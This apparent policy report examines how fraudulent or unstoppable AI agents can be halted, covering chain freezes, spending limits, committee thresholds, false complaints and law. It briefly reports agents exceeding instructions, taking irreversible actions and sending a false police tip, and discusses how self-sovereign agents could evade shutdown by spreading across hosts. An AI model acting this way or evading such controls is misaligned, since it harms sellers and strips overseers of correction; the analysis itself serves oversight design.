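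Critics think a chain loses its one advantage over a bank if a committee can take someone's coins. NewsBTC says the April freeze on Arbitrum overrode the normal finality of money on the chain. Brooks (2026) raised the concern again after the October freeze in *Arbitrum's $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks*.

A stronger version of the objection is that the same power could be used against others, because the function that impersonated the thief was not limited to thieves. In replies to Arbitrum's April notice, several participants supported the freeze but asked what would stop nine people from doing the same in a less clear case, perhaps because a government insisted. The council had published no criteria for when it would act, so an agent's owner in a dispute over unpaid invoices might reasonably worry about a freeze.

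Defenders reply that the power is old and public, "a feature WE ALL KNOW ABOUT" in one participant's words, and that anyone who dislikes it can keep their coins elsewhere. They add that waiting for a vote would have given the thief weeks to move the money.

Other chains have similar powers. In November 2025, researchers at Bybit reported that 16 of the 166 blockchains they examined had functions for freezing accounts, and judged that another 19 could add one with small changes. Those 35 are only about a fifth of the total, but the 16 include large chains such as BNB Chain and Sui. A chain without a freezing function can also add one if enough of its validators install new software.

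The defenders seem right that these powers already exist, but that doesn't answer the request for limits on them. Arbitrum lets a small group freeze coins but requires a wider vote to release them, which is better than letting the same nine people do both. Who should hold emergency powers over agents is a separate question.

### What happens to the purchasing agent's money

Suppose the agent's wallet contains the $12,000 from its credit fraud, $10,000 in a stablecoin and $2,000 in ether. The agent has also set up a contract with no pause key that pays its server rent every month.

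| What the agent has | Who can stop it | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stablecoin in the wallet | The issuer | The agent can exchange it for ether before the freeze |
| Ether in the wallet | Almost certainly nobody | An exchange that recognises the address can refuse to turn it into dollars |
| Stablecoin in the rent contract | The issuer, by blacklisting the contract's address | The contract keeps trying to pay, and each payment fails |
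| Ether in the rent contract | Nobody | The contract keeps paying, but the hosting company can refuse the money |

The sellers should contact the stablecoin's issuer first, with the wallet's address and the signed orders. They shouldn't expect an answer in 37 minutes, the response time for the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, because an issuer may want a police request or a court order before it freezes one customer's $10,000. If the sellers warn the agent's owner at the same time, the owner can exchange the stablecoin within a minute.

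A successful freeze would still leave the agent with only its $2,000 of ether, enough to pay for its AI model for less than 12 weeks instead of the 71 that the full $12,000 would have covered. If the agent were on Arbitrum, the Security Council could in theory take the ether as well, though it has done this only in cases involving tens of millions of dollars.

### Spending limits and permissions that expire

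Restricting a wallet is much easier before anything goes wrong. A wallet can be a contract with rules about who may spend from it. The company keeps the main key offline and gives the agent a second key with limited permission. That permission might let the agent spend up to $1,000 of stablecoin a day, paying only addresses on an approved list, and expire after 24 hours unless the company renews it.

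If an attacker takes over the agent, the contract still rejects any payment outside these rules. The company can cancel the permission with one transaction, which takes effect when a validator includes it in a block, usually within seconds. If the company does nothing, the permission eventually expires.

If the contract starts a new count at midnight, an attacker who takes over at noon can spend $1,000 that day and another $1,000 the next morning before the permission expires. The company can therefore lose at most $2,000, twice the daily limit, however fast the agent works.

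An owner who automates the renewals loses much of this protection. A false police tip sent by an Anthropic model became public 83 days later, and a fault that went unnoticed for that long could cost about $83,000 at $1,000 a day. A monthly spending limit, or requiring a person to approve each week's renewal, would keep the loss much smaller.

Unlike the action budgets in credentials, a spending limit on a blockchain doesn't depend on sellers sharing their counts, because every payment from the wallet passes through the same contract. The company should still divide the total among its 50 sub-agents, because if each had the full $1,000 a day, together they could spend $50,000 a day.

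A contract can collect stablecoin from a wallet only after the owner approves it, and many apps ask for approval of an unlimited amount so that customers don't have to approve each payment. The approval stays in force after the agent stops running, so a company that shuts down its agent should also cancel every approval the wallet has given or move the money to a new wallet.

These rules limit an agent's payments but not its orders, so they would not have stopped the purchasing agent's credit fraud. An owner who plans a fraud can also raise the limit or keep money in another wallet.

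Spending limits are more useful against an agent that might later have no operator. Before giving the agent its keys, its developers could put its money in a contract that allows spending only while a named person or organisation renews the permission every month. If nobody renews it, the agent can't use that money to pay for its server or model, and nobody has to find the agent first. The limit covers only money in that contract, so a developer who wants it to be reliable should have the agent's customers pay into the contract directly.

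## Who may order a stop, and how mistakes are undone

The verification firm can suspend the purchasing agent's credential within minutes, and the stablecoin's issuer can freeze most of the agent's money. Both might have to decide based on a few complaints. If they act and the complaints are wrong, an honest company can't buy the parts it needs.

### Seven possible deciders

| Who decides | Speed | What could corrupt the decision | What holds the decider to account | Reach |
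|---|---|---|---|---|
| The principal | Seconds | The principal may be the fraudster | Courts, if anyone can find it | Its own agents, in any country |
| Each seller, for itself | Seconds | A grudge or a mistake | Lost sales | Its own orders |
| An issuer with published rules | Minutes after a complaint | False complaints, or pressure from a large customer | Its contracts, and sellers that may stop trusting it | Every seller that checks its credentials |
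| A committee | Hours | Bribes, threats or hacking | Whoever appoints the members | Whatever its members' keys or contracts control |
| A vote | Weeks | A few people with many votes | Very little | The same as a committee |
| A court | Hours for a temporary order, often years for a final one | Evidence from only one side | Appeals | Its own country, and companies that do business there |
| A regulator | Days to months | Political pressure or lobbying | Courts and lawmakers | Its own country or bloc |

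The principal is the best party to ask first, because it can act at once and suffers the consequences if it stops its own agent needlessly. Sellers can also act at once, and a seller's mistake affects only its own trade. But 40 sellers deciding separately could each lose $500 before any of them recognised the fraud.

An issuer can protect all of those sellers with one decision. Published rules make it harder for the issuer to favour a large customer, because anyone can compare the decision with the rule. But very precise rules also help fraudsters. If the issuer suspends an agent after two complaints in a week, a careful fraudster will avoid suspension by cheating only one seller a week.

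Votes suit decisions that can wait, such as what to do with money a blockchain council has already frozen. Voting power often depends on how many tokens a person holds. Hu and Rong (2026) note in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* that such votes favour the wealthy, attract few voters and exclude people without tokens. A seller the agent cheated might therefore have no say.

A court can hear both sides and compel a reluctant company to act. It can also forbid a stop, as a court did for a DigiCert customer. But parties in other countries may ignore its orders. In 2006, the American email marketer e360 Insight sued Spamhaus, then based in Britain, for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus stopped defending the case, and a court in Illinois awarded e360 $11.7 million, which was reduced to $3 after two appeals. Spamhaus didn't accept that the court had authority over it and kept operating.

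### How many people should have to agree

A committee can require any number of its members to approve a stop. Requiring fewer approvals makes a stop faster but the committee easier to corrupt. Suppose a committee has five members, each with an 80% chance of answering within an hour and a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control through a bribe, a threat or a stolen key.

| Members who must agree | Chance that enough answer within an hour | Chance that an attacker controls enough to order a stop |
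|---|---|---|
| One | 99.97% | 23% |
| Two | 99.3% | 2.3% |
| Three | 94% | 0.12% |
| Four | 74% | 0.003% |

The five-member committee could let any two members suspend an agent for a few days but require four to revoke its credentials permanently. An attacker who controlled two members could then order suspensions. The attacker could also block every permanent revocation, because only three honest members would remain.

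These figures assume that members fail independently. If all five worked for the same company, one lawsuit or break-in might affect them all, so a committee should draw its members from different organisations and countries.

### When weak evidence justifies a stop

Suppose a seller reports an unpaid order, and the verification firm has found that one in five such complaints involves a fraudulent agent. If the purchasing agent is fraudulent, it will obtain another $20,000 of parts before sellers notice their unpaid invoices. If it is honest, each day of suspension costs its company $1,000 in delayed work, and permanently revoking its credential and refusing a replacement would cost the company $60,000.

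| Decision | Cost if the agent is fraudulent (20%) | Cost if it is honest (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $20,000 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Suspend for one day | $0 | $1,000 | $800 |
| Revoke permanently | $0 | $60,000 | $48,000 |

The agent is probably honest, but suspending it for a day is still the cheapest choice. In general, stopping an agent costs less than doing nothing when

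p > C ÷ (C + H)

where p is the chance that the agent is fraudulent, C is the cost of stopping an honest one, and H is the harm that a stop prevents. The firm should therefore suspend the agent for a day if the chance of fraud is above about 5%. For permanent revocation, the threshold is 75%.

Even 75% confidence of fraud is too low to justify permanent revocation if the firm can suspend the agent and investigate first. Suppose a one-day review costs $500 and reliably settles the question. Revoking permanently without a review would then be cheaper only if the firm were already more than 99% sure of fraud.

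The same figures suggest when a suspension should end. Its expected cost to an honest company rises by $800 a day, and the fraud it prevents is worth $4,000 in total, so after five days it has cost as much as it is likely to save. If the firm has found no further evidence by then, it should lift the suspension.

In practice, suspensions don't stop every order, because some sellers don't check for them. If a suspension prevented only half of the fraud, the threshold for a one-day suspension would rise from about 5% to 9%. The cost to an honest business affects the threshold more. If the agent bought supplies for a hospital and each day without them cost $50,000, the firm would need to be at least 71% sure before suspending it for a day.

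In such a case, restricting the agent may be better than suspending it. *Law at the Speed of AI* suggests narrowing an agent's authority when a complete stop would cause serious losses. Sellers could let the hospital's agent keep ordering but require payment in advance, which would prevent credit fraud without cutting off supplies.

### False complaints as a weapon

If a firm suspends agents on weak evidence, an agent's competitors can easily attack it with false complaints. YouTube has had this problem with copyright complaints, which can lead to a creator losing their whole channel. In 2019, it sued Christopher Brady, alleging that he had filed false complaints against people who made Minecraft videos and demanded money to withdraw them. He apologised and agreed to pay $25,000.

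A competitor could use the same method against the purchasing agent. One false complaint would cost the company $1,000 a day, and a new complaint each week might keep the agent suspended most of the time.

False complaints can also protect fraudsters. Suppose the firm normally gets 100 complaints a month, of which 20 are true. If someone sends it another 400 false ones, only 4% of the total are true, which is below the 5% threshold. A single complaint would no longer justify a suspension, so real fraudsters would have more time before being suspended.

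The firm could require complainants to sign their complaints and put down a $1,000 deposit, which they would lose if the firm found that they had lied. A small seller that had just lost $500 might not be able to afford this, so the firm could waive the deposit for sellers it already knew. It could also stop further complaints from the same source from extending a suspension.

An intruder in the firm's own systems could do far more damage, because one new status list can suspend every agent the firm covers. The firm could let a single employee suspend only a few agents an hour and require several people to approve larger suspensions.

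### Undoing a mistaken stop

Honest accusers can also cause a harmful stop. In June 2014, Microsoft persuaded a US court to give it control of more than 20 domains belonging to No-IP, a company that provides web addresses for home computers. Criminals were using some of those addresses to control malware, and the court granted the request without first hearing from No-IP. Microsoft planned to block only the criminals' traffic, but its servers couldn't handle the remaining traffic, and No-IP reported that about 1.8 million customers lost service. Microsoft returned the domains within days and later expressed regret.

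No-IP could see what had happened and respond immediately, but the owner of Dajaz1, a hip-hop blog, had much more trouble. US officials seized the blog's domain in November 2010 over alleged copyright infringement, secretly obtained extensions of the time limit, and returned the domain more than a year later without having brought a case. A time limit gives little protection if the people who ordered the stop can keep extending it without hearing the other side.

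The verification firm could handle a complaint about the purchasing agent as follows.

| When | What the firm does |
|---|---|
| Immediately | Suspends the credential and sends the company the complaint, the evidence and instructions for appealing |
| Within one day | Has someone who didn't order the suspension review it |
| After five days | Lifts the suspension unless the reviewer has found stronger evidence |
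| As soon as it finds a mistake | Restores the credential and sends a correction to everyone it warned |
| Within 30 days of a mistake | Pays the company a fixed amount for each day of suspension |

*Law at the Speed of AI* would let the parties to a contract agree on notice periods, during which a company could fix a problem before its agent loses authority. That would work for a late payment or an expired insurance policy, but not for a suspected fraud, where the firm should suspend the agent first.

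US copyright law offers a model for appeals. A web host that removes a customer's material after a complaint must notify the customer. If the customer objects, the host must restore the material 10 to 14 business days later, unless the complainant sues. A host that ignores these steps can lose its legal protection. That wait would be far too long for a company whose agent buys parts every day, but the same steps would work with shorter deadlines.

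Sellers may keep refusing the agent's orders after its credential is restored. Those with an old copy of the status list will do so until they fetch a new one. Others may have copied the complaint into their own blocklists, where the firm can't delete it. The firm should therefore sign a correction that the company can show to any seller.

The company and the verification firm could agree on compensation in advance, so nobody has to prove the exact loss. A firm that paid for every mistake itself might become too reluctant to suspend agents. The sellers could pay instead, since they benefit when the firm stops a fraud. In the example, every 100 one-day suspensions would stop 20 fraudulent agents and save sellers $400,000. Paying the 80 honest companies $1,000 each would cost $80,000, so sellers would still be much better off.

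### Should people build agents that nobody can stop?

Builders of self-sovereign agents deliberately leave out an off switch. To find out why, Hu, Liu and Rong interviewed 13 people with experience of such agents and studied ten public talks for *Trustless Autonomy* (2025). The main reason was distrust of the people and companies who would otherwise control the agents. If strangers deposit money with an agent, anyone who can change its software may be able to steal that money. One developer argued that an agent that holds its own keys is safer because no human can suddenly sell off its tokens.

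The best argument for agents without an off switch is that any off switch can be misused. A thief could steal it, an employee could take a bribe to use it, or a government could demand it to shut down an agent it disliked. Depositors don't have to worry about any of this if nobody can interfere with the agent.

They do have to trust the AI model. In Spore.fun, a contest between self-sovereign agents, people flooded an agent's social media feed with posts about a token until the agent believed it owned that token. Hu and colleagues note that sealing an agent protects it from a dishonest operator but also prevents an honest operator from correcting it.

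Some interviewees wanted a limited way to intervene. One suggested human counsellors who could veto unusual or risky actions, and another suggested a group that could jointly freeze an agent. Spore.fun has an automatic rule instead. If the market value of an agent's tokens falls for two weeks, its server stops running the agent. No person can abuse this rule, but it responds only to falling prices, so a profitable fraud could continue.

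Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, expects self-sovereign agents to appear regardless of the law. He opposes a complete ban because it would keep harmless agents out of legal work and push them towards crime, much as the War on Drugs worsened many of the drug trade's problems. He would give every agent a permanent identifier that shows whether a human is responsible for it. Businesses could then blacklist agents that commit crimes, and those agents' assets would be frozen. Agents without a responsible human would also face limits on buying property or operating machines such as bulldozers.

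This plan gives agents a reason to behave well, but it works only if a blacklisted agent can't get another identifier. Ball acknowledges nobody is close to building such a system and doubts the US government could build one alone.

Others think nobody should deploy an agent without an accountable owner and a way to stop it. *Law at the Speed of AI* makes the strongest case for this, based on the ordinary duty to guard against foreseeable harm. Because agents have already exceeded their instructions and taken irreversible actions, a company director can't call such harm unforeseeable, even if nobody could have predicted the particular act. An off switch is a modest precaution compared with the damage an agent could do at high speed, so a responsible director wouldn't approve an agent without one.

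The paper promotes its authors' own registration system, but its argument doesn't depend on it. The argument's main weakness is that someone who releases an agent anonymously has no company to protect and may not care about a director's duties. The paper also proposes that businesses refuse unregistered agents, which would limit what such a person could gain.

Hu and Rong start from cases the law can't reach, where nobody knows who is responsible for a system or the responsible person can't change it. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, a developer of Tornado Cash, to more than five years in prison, but its contracts kept running. Hu and Rong would therefore build limits into the infrastructure that agents use, so that forbidden actions fail.

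Under ERC-8183, a draft Ethereum standard, a program holds a customer's payment until an evaluator confirms that the work is done. If sellers shipped parts only after the purchasing agent had paid into such a program, the agent couldn't commit credit fraud, no matter who controlled it.

Whoever designs these limits has a great deal of power, so Hu and Rong set four conditions. The designers need legitimate authority, the people affected must be able to challenge and change the rules, everyone must be able to understand what the rules do, and nobody should be able to use them to dominate others. They suggest upgrade procedures and rules that lapse unless people renew them. They acknowledge that a few developers could capture the system, and that agents could move to infrastructure with looser rules.

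These positions differ partly over facts that nobody has established.

| Question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Do operators abuse off switches more often than agents without one go wrong? | If so, the builders have a stronger case |
| Can self-sovereign agents earn enough from legal work? | If not, allowing them to work won't keep them from crime, as Ball hopes |
| Can most agents run without a commercial model or host? | If not, those companies can enforce a requirement for an accountable owner |
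| Can agents easily move to infrastructure with fewer limits? | If so, the limits that Hu and Rong propose will fail unless most systems adopt them |

Some evidence suggests that agents of this kind need commercial models and hosts. One developer told Hu and colleagues in 2025 that most such agents collapsed when they lost their data feeds or access to outside services. Ball thinks groups of agents will still have to pay for computing, but could spread across dozens of cloud hosts and different model providers, which would make them much harder to stop.

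The builders' argument is also much stronger for some agents than for others. The purchasing agent holds no deposits from strangers, and it buys on credit, so sellers need to know that someone will pay. For an agent that holds deposits, a switch that could stop payments but not redirect them would remove much of the risk of theft. Whoever held the switch could still use it for blackmail or censorship, so there is good reason to require several people to approve each freeze and to make each freeze expire.

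### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act has the most explicit rules about stopping AI systems. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that a human overseer can interrupt them with a stop button or a similar procedure. A company using such a system must suspend its use if the company has reason to believe that it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. National authorities can order a company to correct or withdraw a dangerous system within at most 15 working days, and can restrict or prohibit the system if the company doesn't comply.

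These rules probably wouldn't help the sellers. The Act's high-risk category includes systems for hiring, judging creditworthiness and running critical infrastructure, but not for buying electronic parts. A deadline set in working days is also too slow for an agent that can place hundreds of orders in a few seconds. The rules for most high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027.

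The law of agency matters more in this case because it helps decide who pays for orders that arrive after a company has withdrawn an agent's authority. Withdrawal ends the agent's actual authority, which the company gave it, but not necessarily its ostensible authority, which the company led others to believe it had.

*Law at the Speed of AI* cites *Drew v Nunn*, an English case from 1879. A husband had led a trader to believe that his wife could buy goods on his behalf. The husband then became insane, which ended her actual authority, but the trader didn't know and kept supplying her. The court held that the husband had to pay.

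Traditional agency law assumes the agent is a person, but a court could apply similar reasoning to software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements.

Suppose the company revokes the purchasing agent's authority at noon, and a regular supplier, unaware of this, accepts an order from the agent at 12:30. The company might still have to pay. The supplier's claim would be weaker if it had agreed to check the status list but hadn't. *Law at the Speed of AI* adds that an entry in a public registry may not count as notice to outsiders unless legislation provides for it. The company should therefore contact its regular suppliers directly as well as revoke the credential.

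Courts have had little chance to decide what safeguards an AI developer owes to outsiders. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The July attack on Hugging Face is one of the incidents behind the case.

### When companies act together

A seller that refuses the purchasing agent on its own takes little legal risk, because businesses can usually choose their customers. Sellers, hosts or model providers that agree together to refuse it may face a claim that they organised an illegal boycott. Reid and colleagues doubted that an operator would have legal protection if it triggered a halt across several platforms.

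American law gives some grounds for that doubt. In 1959, the New York Stock Exchange ordered its members to disconnect their private telephone lines to Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Texas, and refused to tell him why. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1963 that the exchange had broken antitrust law because it had given him no notice of the charges and no chance to answer them. Companies that jointly cut off an agent would be in a stronger legal position if they gave its owner notice and a chance to respond.

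A 2015 US law protected companies from antitrust claims when they shared information about cyber threats, but it did not permit boycotts. Congress let the law lapse in 2025 and then renewed it only for short periods. A host that suspends an honest customer by mistake could also face a claim for breach of contract.

Lawmakers could protect companies that jointly stop an agent in good faith if they publish their reasons, notify the owner and let the stop expire after a few days. Protection for longer stops could depend on a court's approval. This would allow companies to respond to emergencies without letting large ones permanently exclude a competitor's agents.

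### The Paris Call and the US–China channel

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and AI companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counts six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries, including Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

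The developers promised to have ways of shutting down "model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. This would cover a commercial model that the purchasing agent reaches through its provider, but not a model that the agent's owner has downloaded.

The signatories also committed to sharing information and setting up early warning systems for serious incidents. They agreed only to explore whether a formal mechanism for cooperation would help. The declaration doesn't give anyone the power to order a stop in another country, and it sets no common limit on risk. Governments recognised the need for clear liability rules for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders, but didn't agree on any.

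Separately, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two countries to share methods for testing models.

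Shortly before the U.S. and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen in November, public statements still didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

A $20,000 fraud is unlikely to count as a serious incident under either arrangement. The channel could help if copies of a dangerous agent were running in both countries, because one government could tell the other which hosts to check. Officials in the second country would still need power under their own law to make those hosts act.
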